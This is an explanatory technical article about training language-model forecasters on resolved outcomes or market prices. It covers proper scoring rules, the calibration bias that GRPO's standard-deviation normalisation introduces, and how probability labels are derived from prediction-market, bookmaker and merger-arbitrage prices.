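# Training forecasters on outcomes and market prices: choosing the target, weighting it and checking it for leakage

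## What a forecaster is trained to match

A probabilistic forecaster takes a question about the future, such as whether a government will lift a tariff by a given date, and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the answer will be yes. Weather services and bookmakers have long made such forecasts, and researchers now train large language models to make them. Training needs a target, a number that the forecast should come close to. The ideal target would be the event's true probability, but nobody can observe it. Developers can instead use either the outcome, recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, or the price at which people were betting on the event beforehand.

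The right forecast for rolling a six with a fair die is 1/6, or about 0.167, but each roll is labelled 1 if it is a six and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who always answers 1/6 never matches a label, even though no better forecast is possible. We know 1/6 is right because the die is symmetric, and we can check it by rolling 600 times and counting the sixes. Neither method works for a tariff decision, which happens once and has no such symmetry.

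The input, x, is everything the model sees when it makes its forecast. The outcome, y, is what happened, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The true probability, p, is the chance of a yes given the input, so it depends on what the forecaster has seen. For example, the chance that a fair die has landed on six is 1/6, but it rises to 1/3 once the forecaster learns that the number is even. Two forecasters with different inputs can therefore give different probabilities for the same question and both be right.

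In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on thousands of questions built this way. One was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model received news articles published up to January 15, and the outcome was determined from later articles. Leakage occurs when anything from after the cutoff reaches the model's input, its memory or the test.

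### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A constant forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a common baseline. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not. Lower is better for both scores, though some authors flip the sign.

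A plausible scoring rule can reward a forecaster for exaggerating. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the cautionary example of a rule that scores her by the probability she assigned to the actual outcome. If she believes the chance of a yes is 70% and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If she reports 100%, her expected score rises to 0.70.

The Brier score does not have this flaw. Write q for the forecast. The event happens with probability p, so the expected score is

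E[(q − y)²] = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
 = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p. For the die, the second term is 5/36, or 0.139, which is the lowest score any forecaster can expect. Always answering 0 matches the outcome on five rolls out of six, but its expected score is higher, at 0.167.

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper. The error rate, which counts how often the forecast fell on the wrong side of 50%, is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives forecasts of 51% and 99% the same score.

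These definitions concern one event with one probability. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) gives the version that training relies on. A strictly proper score, averaged over all inputs and outcomes, is lowest only when the forecast for almost every input x equals the probability of a yes given x. A developer can therefore train only on outcomes recorded as zeros and ones, without knowing any true probabilities, and the optimal forecast is still p. This guarantee holds for the average over the whole population of questions. On a finite set, training with different proper rules leads to somewhat different forecasts.

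The Brier and log scores differ most for extreme forecasts. A Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the log penalty is infinite when a forecast gives zero probability to something that then happens. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues compared solar flare forecasts in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023). The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite log score, because it had given zero probability to something that happened. Turtel and colleagues avoid infinite penalties by keeping every forecast between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the log penalty at about 6.9.

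### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is calibrated if events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Discrimination is the separate skill of giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster says 30% every morning. She has perfect calibration but no discrimination, and her Brier score is 0.21. Another forecaster says 51% before every rainy day and 49% before every dry one. He separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly, but his probabilities are badly calibrated, and he gets a worse score of 0.24. His forecasts would still be far more useful to anyone who noticed the pattern, because they could replace 51% with 100% and 49% with 0%.

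Proper scores reward both calibration and discrimination. Dimitriadis and colleagues split an average score into miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. To measure calibration alone, researchers often use the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into bins, take the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. For discrimination they use the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen yes event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen no event. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

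Calibration and discrimination can change by very different amounts. When Turtel and colleagues trained their model on outcomes with the log score, its calibration error on unseen questions fell from 0.110 to 0.043, while its AUC rose only from 0.725 to 0.741.

### What a market price measures

A prediction market sells contracts on yes/no questions. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens before a deadline and nothing otherwise, and a No contract does the reverse. The price is usually read as a probability. In a liquid market, a Yes contract trading at $0.60 suggests a 60% chance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Such prices have become plentiful. Exchanges registered with the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, listed about five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020 and about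 1,600 in 2025, the commission reports in the Federal Register (2026).

The price in a prediction market is usually close to the traders' average estimate of the event's probability. Suppose a contract costs $0.60 and pays $1 if the event happens. A trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to collect $0.70 on average, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who puts it at 50% sells, which pushes it down. The price settles where buying and selling balance. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) calculated this price for traders with logarithmic utility, for whom an extra dollar matters less the richer they are. Each such trader buys or sells in proportion to her wealth and to the gap between her belief and the price. The price therefore equals the traders' average belief if belief and wealth are unrelated, and an average weighted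 by wealth if they are related. Under most other attitudes to risk, the price stayed close to the average belief, typically within a percentage point when beliefs were moderately spread.

Their example is the 2004 US presidential election. The day before the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election traded at $0.55, while about 62% of people polled thought Bush was more likely to win. These figures are consistent because the polls counted the people who put his chance above one half, while the price tracked the average probability people gave him. Under each set of assumptions that Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, that average was near 0.55.

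The market price, m, is a proxy target, a measurable quantity that developers use in training in place of the true probability. It can come from a prediction market, betting odds or an asset price. Even if it reflects the traders' average belief, it can differ from the true probability because traders can share a mistake and prices have known biases. Traders may also have information that is missing from the model's input.

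A forecaster can also be trained to match a weighted average of the outcome y and the market price m. This blended target is z = (1 − w)y + wm, where the blend weight w ranges from 0 (outcome only) to 1 (price only). With a price of 0.60 and a blend weight of 0.5, the target is 0.80 if the event happened and 0.30 if it did not.

### Two ways of training

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model an input and a target, then adjusts the model's parameters to move its output towards the target. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), for example, the input is a research goal and two competing ideas, and the target is a label recording which idea did better in tests. Training minimises the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The target can also be a fraction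 instead of 0 or 1, such as a market price or a blend of price and outcome.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers the same question several times without being shown a correct answer, each time writing out reasoning that ends in a probability. A scoring rule turns each forecast into a reward, and training makes the responses that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Future-as-Label* (2026) samples four forecasts per event, and Turtel and colleagues sampled eight. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that supervised fine-tuning works on the forecast itself, while reinforcement learning can also change the steps that lead to it, such as what the model searches for.

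The example below shows the effect of a single outcome. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, the model produces the four forecasts listed, and the reward is the negative Brier score. The middle columns give each forecast's reward minus the group average.

| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average when p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | +0.185 | +0.005 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | +0.075 | +0.015 |
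| 0.7 | +0.045 | −0.055 | +0.005 |
| 0.8 | +0.095 | −0.205 | −0.025 |

If the event happens, training reinforces 0.8 the most and discourages 0.6, the correct answer. If it does not happen, training reinforces 0.5. The 0.6 forecast scores best only on average over many such questions, and by a margin much smaller than the swings that any single outcome causes. If the developer instead scored the forecasts against a market price of 0.65, those swings would disappear, but training would steadily favour forecasts near 0.65, which is slightly too high.

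### Goodhart's law

Any proxy brings a known hazard. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, writing about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone leans on it for control. In the form that matters for training, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once it is optimised. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

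- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone (an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019)).
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into unusual territory, where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: acting on the system breaks the link, as when a builder picks a site by its wind speed and the new windmills then slow the wind.
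- Adversarial: other people with goals of their own exploit the proxy, as in the story of the colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed them.

Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the regressional form of Goodhart's law is unavoidable with any inexact measure. A market price is inexact, so a model that matches it closely enough will reproduce the traders' errors along with their knowledge.

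### Noise against error

Unlike a price, the outcome is an unbiased target, because its average over many cases with the same input is the true probability. But it is noisy, and the die lets us compare this noise with a price's bias. Suppose a bookmaker always prices a six at 0.20, which is 0.033 too high. After a single roll, this price is a far better guide than the outcome, which has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 0.37. The error of the average outcome shrinks with the square root of the number of rolls and reaches 0.033 at 125 rolls. Beyond that, the average outcome is the better guide, since the bookmaker's error stays the same.

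Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, reason the same way about real questions. They favour the market price when the training data contain few similar events and the outcome when the data contain many, and they suggest that using both may sometimes give a better estimate than either alone. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between the two as trading variance for bias. This trade-off is easy to calculate for a die, but US presidential elections happen only once every four years, and nobody knows how far the market price of any one of them was from the truth. A developer therefore has to decide how to weight the outcome and the price without knowing the variance or the bias.

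## Training on outcomes alone, and what the noise costs

When the blend weight is 0, the outcome is the only target. Several groups have trained language models this way since 2025, mostly with reinforcement learning. Some of these models forecast better than models many times their size. Others answered 50% to every question, or gave probabilities of 0 or 1 to events that were far from certain.

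### From question to update

The developer first collects questions that resolved after the model's original training data ends, so that the model cannot remember the answers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, and another 100,000 that a language model wrote from sources such as news articles. *Future-as-Label*, from the same company, Lightning Rod Labs, uses only generated questions. A language model reads the news up to a cutoff date and writes a question about what might happen next. A second language model, which can read later articles, decides whether the event happened, and the developers discard any question it cannot settle with confidence.

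For each Polymarket question, Turtel and colleagues drew a random forecast date between the market's opening and its scheduled close, and put news headlines from before that date in the prompt. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the model search for news with a tool that returns only articles available by the forecast date, so training can improve the searches as well as the forecasts. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains the model on questions that are still open, so the reward arrives only once the event resolves.

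The model then makes several forecasts from the same prompt, and a scoring rule turns each one into a reward. Under the Brier reward, −(q − y)², a response without a readable probability usually gets −1, the worst possible reward.

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares the responses in a group. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group average. The update applies that advantage to every token the model wrote, including the reasoning, so a response that found the decisive article but misjudged it gets the same advantage for both steps. Xu and colleagues list this weak assignment of credit among the drawbacks of outcome rewards.

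Turtel and colleagues trained the model on each question only once, in chronological order. Repeated passes led to severe overfitting, because the model began to learn the answers to questions it had already received feedback on.

### One outcome for the whole group

All the responses in a group share one outcome, so the highest forecast gets the highest reward if the event happens and the lowest reward if it does not, regardless of how good the reasoning in each response is.

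Suppose the model makes eight forecasts of the probability that a minister will resign this month, ranging from 5% to 15%, and the true probability is 5%. If she resigns, training favours the responses nearest 15%. The model's forecasts for similar questions all drift upwards, even though the lowest forecast was the right one. Averaging out this luck requires more questions. Sampling 80 responses to the same question instead of eight would not help, because all 80 would be scored on the same resignation.

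The size of the problem is easy to calculate for the Brier reward. The push on a forecast q is the slope of the reward, 2(y − q). Take a true probability of 0.6 and a forecast of 0.7, which is slightly too high. The push is +0.6 if the event happens and −1.4 if it does not, so the average push is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × (−1.4) = −0.2.

On average, training lowers the forecast, as it should. But the event happens 60% of the time, so most individual questions push the forecast the wrong way. The push typically differs from its average by 0.98, about five times the average itself. Averaging over 100 such questions cuts this error to about 0.1, half the average push.

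Asking about the same event on several dates does not add outcomes either. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 3,965 forecasting tasks, but these came from 1,028 Polymarket events, each with several forecast dates, so they had at most 1,028 independent outcomes. The model still did better than with one date per event, because it practised with different evidence on each date.

### Dividing by the spread

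After subtracting the group average, standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This keeps updates at a similar size from question to question, and developers adopted it for tasks such as mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes the model overconfident when the outcome is uncertain.

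The spread of the rewards depends on the outcome. For the same four forecasts of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the Brier rewards run from −0.25 to −0.04 if the event happens, with a standard deviation of 0.079. If it does not, they run from −0.64 to −0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.146. Dividing by these standard deviations gives a yes almost twice as much weight relative to a no as it should have. The table shows the advantages after division, again with a true probability of 0.6, and the last column repeats the correct averages.

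| Forecast | If the event happens | If it does not | Average when p = 0.6 | Average without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.46 | +1.27 | −0.37 | +0.005 |
| 0.6 | −0.32 | +0.51 | +0.02 | +0.015 |
| 0.7 | +0.57 | −0.38 | +0.19 | +0.005 |
| 0.8 | +1.20 | −1.41 | +0.16 | −0.025 |

Without division, a forecast of 0.6 does best and 0.8 does worst. With division, 0.7 does best and 0.8 comes second. A high forecast should bring a small gain when the event happens and a large loss when it does not, and the division removes much of that difference in size.

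Ye and colleagues derived the target probability for training with division. For large groups, each outcome's target is proportional to its true probability divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome. In the example, yes gets 0.6/0.079 and no gets 0.4/0.146. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives yes a target of 0.73 instead of 0.6.

The target also moves as the model changes. If the forecasts in a group all lie close to some value q, a small change in the forecast alters the Brier reward in proportion to 1 − q after a yes and in proportion to q after a no. The two spreads have the same ratio. Putting this into the formula of Ye and colleagues, and ignoring a small constant that prevents division by zero, gives

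odds of the target = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q).

The true odds for p = 0.6 are 1.5. If the model forecasts the correct 0.6, its target has odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or a probability of 0.69. Once it forecasts 0.69, the target rises to 0.77, and the forecasts continue towards 1. For any true probability below 0.5, they drift towards 0 instead. Switching to the log score does not help, because the two spreads have this same ratio under any smooth proper scoring rule.

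The division does little harm early in training if the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the rewards then have the same spread under both outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec found in simulations that the bias appears as the forecasts gather around the true probability, and grows as they become more extreme. Ye and colleagues note that with more than two possible outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

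Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden chance of a yes. The model could give any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. After training with the division, it answered 1% for every category with a true chance below one half and 99% for every category above it. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division.

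They then trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on real biological experiments to forecast whether turning down one gene in a cell would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity. The calibration error was 0.292 when the algorithm divided by the spread and 0.036 when it did not. Two other algorithms that do not divide by the spread, PPO and RLOO, also gave good calibration. Accuracy, the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, was 67% or 68% in every case, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the poor calibration.

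The effect also appears with news events. When Turtel and colleagues trained a model with the division in 2025, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. One response described the chance of Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event as "extremely low, almost zero" and gave a forecast of 0.000. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were in these ranges.

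However, removing the division led some responses to switch between English and Chinese mid-sentence or break down into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues therefore added penalties for foreign-language passages, nonsense text and missing explanations. With these penalties and the larger set of questions, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, and gibberish became less common.

Standard GRPO can also penalise the model for moving too far from a reference version. In their 2026 comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues dropped both this penalty and the division. With the penalty, the model no longer maximises the expected score alone, so the true probability may not be its best answer.

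### Results with thousands of questions

With these changes, training on outcomes alone has produced clear improvements. The table shows results from three Lightning Rod Labs studies. The test questions differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Study | Training questions | Test questions | Brier score before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
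| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 110,000 | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| *Future-as-Label* | 5,120 | 500 generated | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.173 → 0.060 |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 (Brier reward) | 7,076 | 965 generated | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |

The 2025 study started from a model with 14 billion parameters. After training, the model beat OpenAI's o1, a leading reasoning model of the time that was probably 10 to 100 times larger and scored 0.202. The trained model was still well behind Polymarket's own prices, which scored 0.151.

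The best result in that study, 0.190, came from a model trained on all 110,000 questions, with seven forecasts combined for each test question. The best model trained on the 10,000 Polymarket questions alone scored 0.199, so most of the improvement needed only those questions. The remaining 0.009 could come from the extra questions or from combining the forecasts, since Turtel and colleagues introduced both at once.

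*Future-as-Label* reports the largest gains, but its starting model was weak. Qwen3-32B scored 0.247 on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, which is barely better than answering 50% every time. Training improved the score to 0.179. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model improved it only to 0.239, so steadier answers alone don't explain the gain. The trained model also beat the untrained Qwen3-235B, which is seven times its size and scored 0.211. The training questions were all generated, so the improvement carried over to questions written by people.

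The choice between the Brier and log scores mattered little for accuracy. In 2026, Turtel and colleagues trained the same model with five proper scoring rules, and all five lowered its Brier score from the original 0.186. The score fell to 0.1648 with the Brier reward and 0.1653 with the log reward. A rule that concentrates on forecasts near 50% helped least, lowering the score to 0.173. The main comparison used one training run per rule, so small differences could be due to chance.

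A group outside Lightning Rod Labs found that the Brier reward made training more stable, and suggests that this is because it is bounded, unlike the log reward. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 generated questions. They sampled eight forecasts per question and did not divide by the spread.

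Mantic's system has two parts, and only the second was trained. First, research agents gather and summarise information about the question. Then the model combines probability distributions for different scenarios to describe when the event might next happen, and the system uses the result to calculate the chance that it happens before the deadline.

Mantic tested the model on a 2025 Metaculus tournament, using a rescaled log score on which a constant 50% gets 0 and perfect foresight gets 100. Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. Without the research and forecasting tools, training added only about 3 points, and the model never reached the full system's pre-training score of 38.6. The research and tools alone therefore helped more than training on outcomes alone, and they also made the training more effective.

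This test may overstate the trained model's skill, because the tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025 and the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025. The model could have learned about events during or after the tournament from the outcomes in its training set. The 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues and *Future-as-Label* avoided this by testing only on forecasts made after the training period.

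Ye and colleagues used far fewer events but trained their model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search as well as forecast. Its Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on events from March to May 2026, and it picked the correct outcome 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. These Brier scores look poor because many questions had several possible answers and the score adds up the squared errors over all of them. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771. They also had the trained and untrained models forecast from each other's evidence, and found that training had improved both the searches and the use of the evidence.

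In *FutureWorld*, accuracy generally improved over eight consecutive days of training on live questions, as measured on a fixed set of 500 questions.

A model can improve its average score just by learning how often the answer is yes, and Xu and colleagues warn that outcome rewards may encourage this in some set-ups. Learning that rate does not explain these results. In the 2026 comparison by Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the test questions resolved yes, so always answering 28.5% would have scored 0.204. The model did better than that even before training. In Mantic's test, always answering 18.8%, the share of yes answers in the previous tournament, would have earned 22.3 points, less than half the trained model's score.

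### Coin flips in place of answers

In a real forecasting question, nobody knows the true probability, so it is hard to measure what the noise in the outcome costs. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, got around this with school arithmetic. Levy selected word problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75 and trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, in three ways:

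- With the correct answer as the target, the reward depended on how close the model came to it. This imitates training on the true probability.
- With a random outcome as the target, Levy treated the answer as a percentage and flipped a weighted coin. A problem with the answer 60 got the label 100 with probability 0.6 and the label 0 otherwise. The best response is still 60, as in training on real outcomes.
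- With a format reward only, the model earned credit for laying out its response properly and learned nothing about the answer.

Levy then measured how often the model gave the exact answer to the original problem. After 512 examples, the figure was about 0.75 for training on the correct answer, 0.65 for training on coin flips and 0.675 for the format reward alone. The coin-flip figure is an average over several runs, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The coin-flip result depended heavily on luck. One early run came close to the result for correct answers, and another was close to the result for the format reward.

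Levy concluded that the noise usually left the model worse off than if it had received no information about the answers. The evidence is weak, because 0.65 is only one standard deviation below 0.675. The gap between coin flips and correct answers is much clearer, at four standard deviations.

Part of that gap may come from the algorithm. Levy used standard GRPO, including the division by the spread, which pushes answers above 50 towards 100 and answers below 50 towards 0. The accuracy measure would count every shifted answer as wrong, even a 61 when the answer is 60, although a forecast of 61% would be almost perfect. This method did badly with random outcomes in a small run, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of the noise from the bias that the division adds.

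### Market prices against resolved questions

Levy also trained models on real events, using market prices in one set of experiments and outcomes in another. For the first, Levy took the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume and used the current price of each as its target. The models received a short summary of relevant news, written by another language model with internet access. The reward was the log score averaged over the two outcomes, with the market price m as the probability of a yes:

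m ln q + (1 − m) ln(1 − q).

This reward is highest when the forecast q equals the price. Levy trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Their average scores ranged from −1.66 to −0.98 before training and from −0.42 to −0.31 after. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that Levy did not train, scored −0.62 on the same questions.

The larger models did not consistently outperform the smallest one. Levy attributes this to the short summaries, which gave every model the same limited information. The prices also limit the best possible score. Even a forecast that matches the price exactly scores −0.69 when the price is 0.50 and −0.20 when it is 0.05, so a score of −0.31 could be close to the best possible if enough of the prices were uncertain.

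For the experiments on outcomes, Levy used resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models could look up versions of Wikipedia articles from before the forecast date. They consistently settled on answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to outcomes being too noisy for efficient training at this scale.

The contrast is weaker evidence for prices than it looks, because the two sets of experiments differed in several other ways. The questions came from different websites. One set of models received a ready-made news summary, while the other had to find useful information in Wikipedia, a harder task with a poorer source of recent news. The measures of success also differed. Levy scored the price-trained models on how closely they matched the price, which would have given them full credit for copying the traders' mistakes, so the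 result does not show how well they forecast the events themselves.

Dividing by the spread is another problem. In a note from October 2026, Levy regretted not removing this step from the experiments on outcomes and wrote that keeping it weakens their results. But the division may not have caused the models to settle on 50%, because it usually pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1. Poor information is another possible cause, since a model that cannot tell likely events from unlikely ones gains little by moving away from the middle. Once every response in a group gives 50%, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so training cannot move the model off that answer.

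Levy also suggested that earlier work by Turtel and colleagues had produced weaker results because it trained on outcomes. The final version of that work, published a few weeks after Levy submitted the thesis, reports that a 14-billion-parameter model beat o1 after training on outcomes alone. The largest model in Levy's Wikipedia experiments was the same size, so neither the noise nor model size can fully explain why Levy's models failed.

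### Win rates in American football

Another way to reduce the noise is to replace the single outcome with an average over similar past cases. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, tried this with National Football League games. At each play, their model estimated the chance that the team with the ball would win.

Training on the actual result of each game failed, and Singh and colleagues give two reasons. First, a single result is noisy, and using many plays from the same game does not reduce that noise because they all share the same result. Second, the updates made the model's written reasoning incoherent.

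They therefore rewarded the model for matching an empirical win rate, the share of past games that teams won from a similar position. With 100 such games, the typical error of the win rate would be at most 0.05, compared with up to 0.5 for a single result. The win rate comes entirely from recorded outcomes, so it requires no betting market or human judgement.

To protect the reasoning, Singh and colleagues either had the model give its forecast directly or left the reasoning out of the update. With direct forecasts, a 7-billion-parameter model became as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading general-purpose model without special training.

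However, the trained model's Brier score was no better than that of the general-purpose model or a simple statistical estimator using the same information. The betting market kept a small advantage, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live game information that the others lacked. Training on win rates taught the model to give well-calibrated forecasts, but forecasts from a table of past results could have been just as accurate.

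The method also needs many comparable cases. Defining "similar" more broadly adds past games to the average and reduces the noise, but it mixes situations with different true probabilities. A football season has thousands of plays, while a question about a particular tariff or election may have no close precedent.

### Why some runs work and others fail

A model can learn to forecast from noisy outcomes. Lightning Rod Labs, Mantic, and Ye and colleagues all showed this on real events, using different models and sources of questions.

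Their runs had several advantages over Levy's. None of their best models used the division by the spread. Most were trained on at least 5,000 questions, and the models had 14 to 120 billion parameters, whereas Levy's coin-flip experiment used 512 examples and a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also gave the models relevant news or let them search for it. The number of questions alone is not decisive, since Ye and colleagues succeeded with 1,028 events, although their model was large and forecast each event on several dates.

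Forecasts can improve despite the damage to written reasoning that Singh and colleagues found. *Future-as-Label* applied its updates to the whole response and still improved on both test sets. A developer therefore has to read samples of the responses as well as track the scores.

Outcomes alone are a workable target for a developer with several thousand resolved questions, a capable starting model and good information for each question, provided that the algorithm does not divide by the spread. With only a few hundred questions, the result can depend on which events happened to occur. Market prices could help most in that situation, but these experiments do not show by how much, because none of them compared outcomes and prices as targets for the same model on the same questions.

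## Turning a market price into a probability label

Training on market prices requires one probability, m, for each question, but markets rarely provide one directly. A prediction-market contract has a last traded price and separate quotes for buyers and sellers. Bookmakers build a profit margin into their odds, and a share price reflects the whole company as well as the event being forecast.

### Prediction-market contracts

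In May 2025 Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, listed a contract on whether monthly consumer price inflation for April would exceed 0.3%. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces the contract's order book from six days before the official figure came out. The last trade was at 28 cents. A trader could buy Yes at 32 cents or No at 72 cents. Buying No at 72 cents amounts to selling Yes at 28 cents, so a trader could buy Yes at 32 cents or sell it at 28.

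The last trade gives a label of 0.28, and the midpoint of the quotes gives 0.30. The last trade probably came from someone accepting the 28-cent quote. If the next trader accepts the 32-cent quote, the label will jump four points without any news. The midpoint avoids these jumps, but it requires a record of past quotes, and many datasets contain only completed trades.

A developer who has only trade data can use the average price weighted by volume. If 100 contracts trade at 0.28 and 300 at 0.32, the label is 0.31. Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, calculate such averages for Polymarket, counting only trades made before a fixed cutoff. When they combine Yes and No trades, they subtract each No price from 1 to convert it to a Yes price. They average all trades before the cutoff for a basketball game, but only those in the 24 hours before it for an inflation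 contract. A longer window smooths out more noise but includes more trades that predate the latest news.

### Bookmaker odds

Decimal odds give the total payout per dollar staked, so a fair bet at odds of 2.00 would win half the time. Suppose a bookmaker offers 2.00 on a home win, 3.50 on a draw and 4.00 on an away win. The inverses are 0.500, 0.286 and 0.250, which add up to 1.036. The extra 0.036 is the bookmaker's margin. Dividing each inverse by 1.036 gives probabilities of 0.483, 0.276 and 0.241, which add up to 1.

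The same arithmetic works for any set of contracts of which exactly one will pay out. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) applies it to contracts on a city's daily high temperature, each covering one temperature range. The method assumes that every price is too high by the same proportion. If a bookmaker takes a larger margin on outsiders, the outsiders' probabilities will still be too high after the division.

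### Asset prices

When one company offers to buy another, the target's share price contains an implicit forecast of whether the deal will close. Write S for the current share price, S_up for its value if the deal closes and S_down for its value if the deal fails. If investors pay exactly the expected value,

S = m × S_up + (1 − m) × S_down,

and solving for m gives

m = (S − S_down)/(S_up − S_down).

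If the share trades at 47, the offer is 50 and the fall-back value is 35, m is 12/15, or 0.80. If the fall-back value is 40, m is 7/10, or 0.70. The share price and the offer are public, but the fall-back value is an estimate, and this modelling choice changes the label by ten percentage points.

Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, estimate the fall-back value, which is the target's share price if the deal fails, from its average price over the 20 days before the announcement. They adjust that average for later stock market movements, scaled by how strongly the share used to follow the market. If the market has fallen since the announcement, the fall-back value falls too, and the same share price implies a higher chance of closing. The fall-back value is still only an estimate, because the price after a failed deal also depends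 on why it failed and whether another buyer might appear.

For cash deals, Jajal and colleagues also discount the offer, since shareholders must wait for their money. At an interest rate of 4%, an offer of 50 payable in 175 days is worth about 49.05 today. In the first example, this raises m from 0.80 to 0.85. If investors expect a higher bid, the share can trade above the offer and the formula gives a value above 1, which they cap at 1. Their m therefore measures the chance that shareholders get either the announced deal or a better one, so a question about whether the original deal will close needs a different label.

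### Prices and average beliefs

A clean price may still differ from traders' average belief. The economist Charles Manski showed in 2004 how large the difference could be if traders were risk-neutral, caring only about expected profit. Such a trader bets her whole budget whenever the price differs even slightly from her belief.

Suppose the price is 0.60 and all traders have equal budgets. A dollar buys 1.67 Yes contracts or 2.5 No contracts, and every Yes contract needs a matching No. The market therefore balances when 60% of traders buy Yes and 40% buy No. We can infer from the price that 60% of traders put the probability above 0.60, but not how far above. If they are barely above it and everyone else believes the event is impossible, the average belief is 0.36. If they are certain of the event and everyone else is just below 0.60, the average is 0.84. For a price of m, the average belief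 lies between m² and 2m − m², and the price is the midpoint of that range.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied that this result depends on traders betting everything they have. Risk-averse traders bet more the further their belief is from the price, which keeps the price at or near the average belief. The remaining gaps between price and average belief were very small for prices between 0.20 and 0.80, and larger near 0 and 1. Traders with little risk aversion move prices towards 0.50, and very cautious traders move them towards 0 or 1.

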